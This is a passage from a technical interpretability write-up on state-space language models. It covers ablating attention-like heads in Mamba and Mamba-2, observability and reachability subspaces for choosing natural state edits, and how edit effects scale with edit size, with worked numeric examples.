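The second set's effect was at least as large as the first's, so the first set wasn't the only important one. But the sets are less independent than their small overlap suggests. On the first eight tokens, the strongest responders had no clear effect without the 13 shared heads. The evidence for two separate sets is stronger for line breaks, where both sets still had clear effects without the heads they shared.

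A joint test supports partial compensation. Switching off the specialists together with heads that responded to two types of token raised the loss on line breaks by 9.36 nats, more than the 6.63-nat sum of the separate increases.

Jiang and Zhang also found that the signal used to select the heads accounted for little of their effect on the loss. Editing the input-dependent part of the step size changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while switching off the heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The two edits aren't fully comparable, because the first left a learned baseline for the step size in place.

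Their retrieval test shows how much the choice of control matters. Switching off the specialists reduced success at finding a planted fact in a 1,024-token text from 30 of 30 trials to none. In Mamba-2, switching off the same number of other heads with large step-size signals left retrieval intact. In the first version of Mamba, the same kind of control also destroyed retrieval, so the result was not specific to the specialists, although switching off a single random set had no effect.

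The observability subspace of a linearised run is unique, but more than one set of directions can be sufficient for a task. Suppose two hidden units both hold the value 1, and the output is tanh(5h₁ + 5h₂). Setting either unit to zero changes the output by only 0.0001, while setting both to zero changes it by 1, so either unit alone is sufficient and neither is necessary. W_o is also almost zero for both units because the output is saturated.

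### Using reachability to choose a natural edit

Many different edits can produce the same small change in an output, and W_c helps to choose one that inputs could also have produced. Let g be the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the state. Among all edits that change the output by an amount c to first order, the one that needs the least total squared input is

δ = c W_c g / (gᵀ W_c g)

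In the three-direction example, the gradient of the current output is (1, 0, 1). The shortest edit that raises the output by one is (0.5, 0, 0.5), but no input can produce it because it moves h₃. The formula gives (1, 0.35, 0) instead. This edit is longer and changes h₂, which doesn't affect the current output, but inputs with a total squared size of 0.19 could have produced it.

Replacing W_c with the covariance of states on ordinary data gives the edit that looks most typical of that data. This is often better for a language model, because W_c allows inputs that no token can supply. Another option is to replace a token, record how the state changes, and use that difference as the edit. The full difference is natural because an actual token change produced it, but the part of it inside a subspace may not be.

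These methods exclude directions such as h₃ by design, so they suit questions about what the network normally does. A test of whether an edit is safe should also include unnatural edits, because someone who can write to the state can set it to values that no input can produce.

### Small edits and large edits

When an edit in the complement of the estimated observability subspace unexpectedly changes the output, measuring how the change grows with the size of the edit helps to explain it. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂² and both units are at zero. The estimated subspace is correctly the line along h₁, but a large edit to h₂ still changes the output. This change grows with the square of the edit, whereas the effect of a direction that the estimate missed, with a gain of 0.05, would grow linearly.

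| Size of edit | Effect along h₁ | Effect along h₂, from curvature | Effect along a missed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

Making the edit ten times larger increases the curvature effect a hundredfold and the effect of the missed direction tenfold. Only the effect of the missed direction is evidence that the linearised estimate was wrong. At an edit size of 1, however, the curvature effect is 20 times larger than the effect of the missed direction, so the correctly estimated unobservable direction is riskier to edit.

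No set of small-edit measurements at one state can rule this out. To test a claim about large edits, the experimenter has to make edits of that size, including edits that combine directions.
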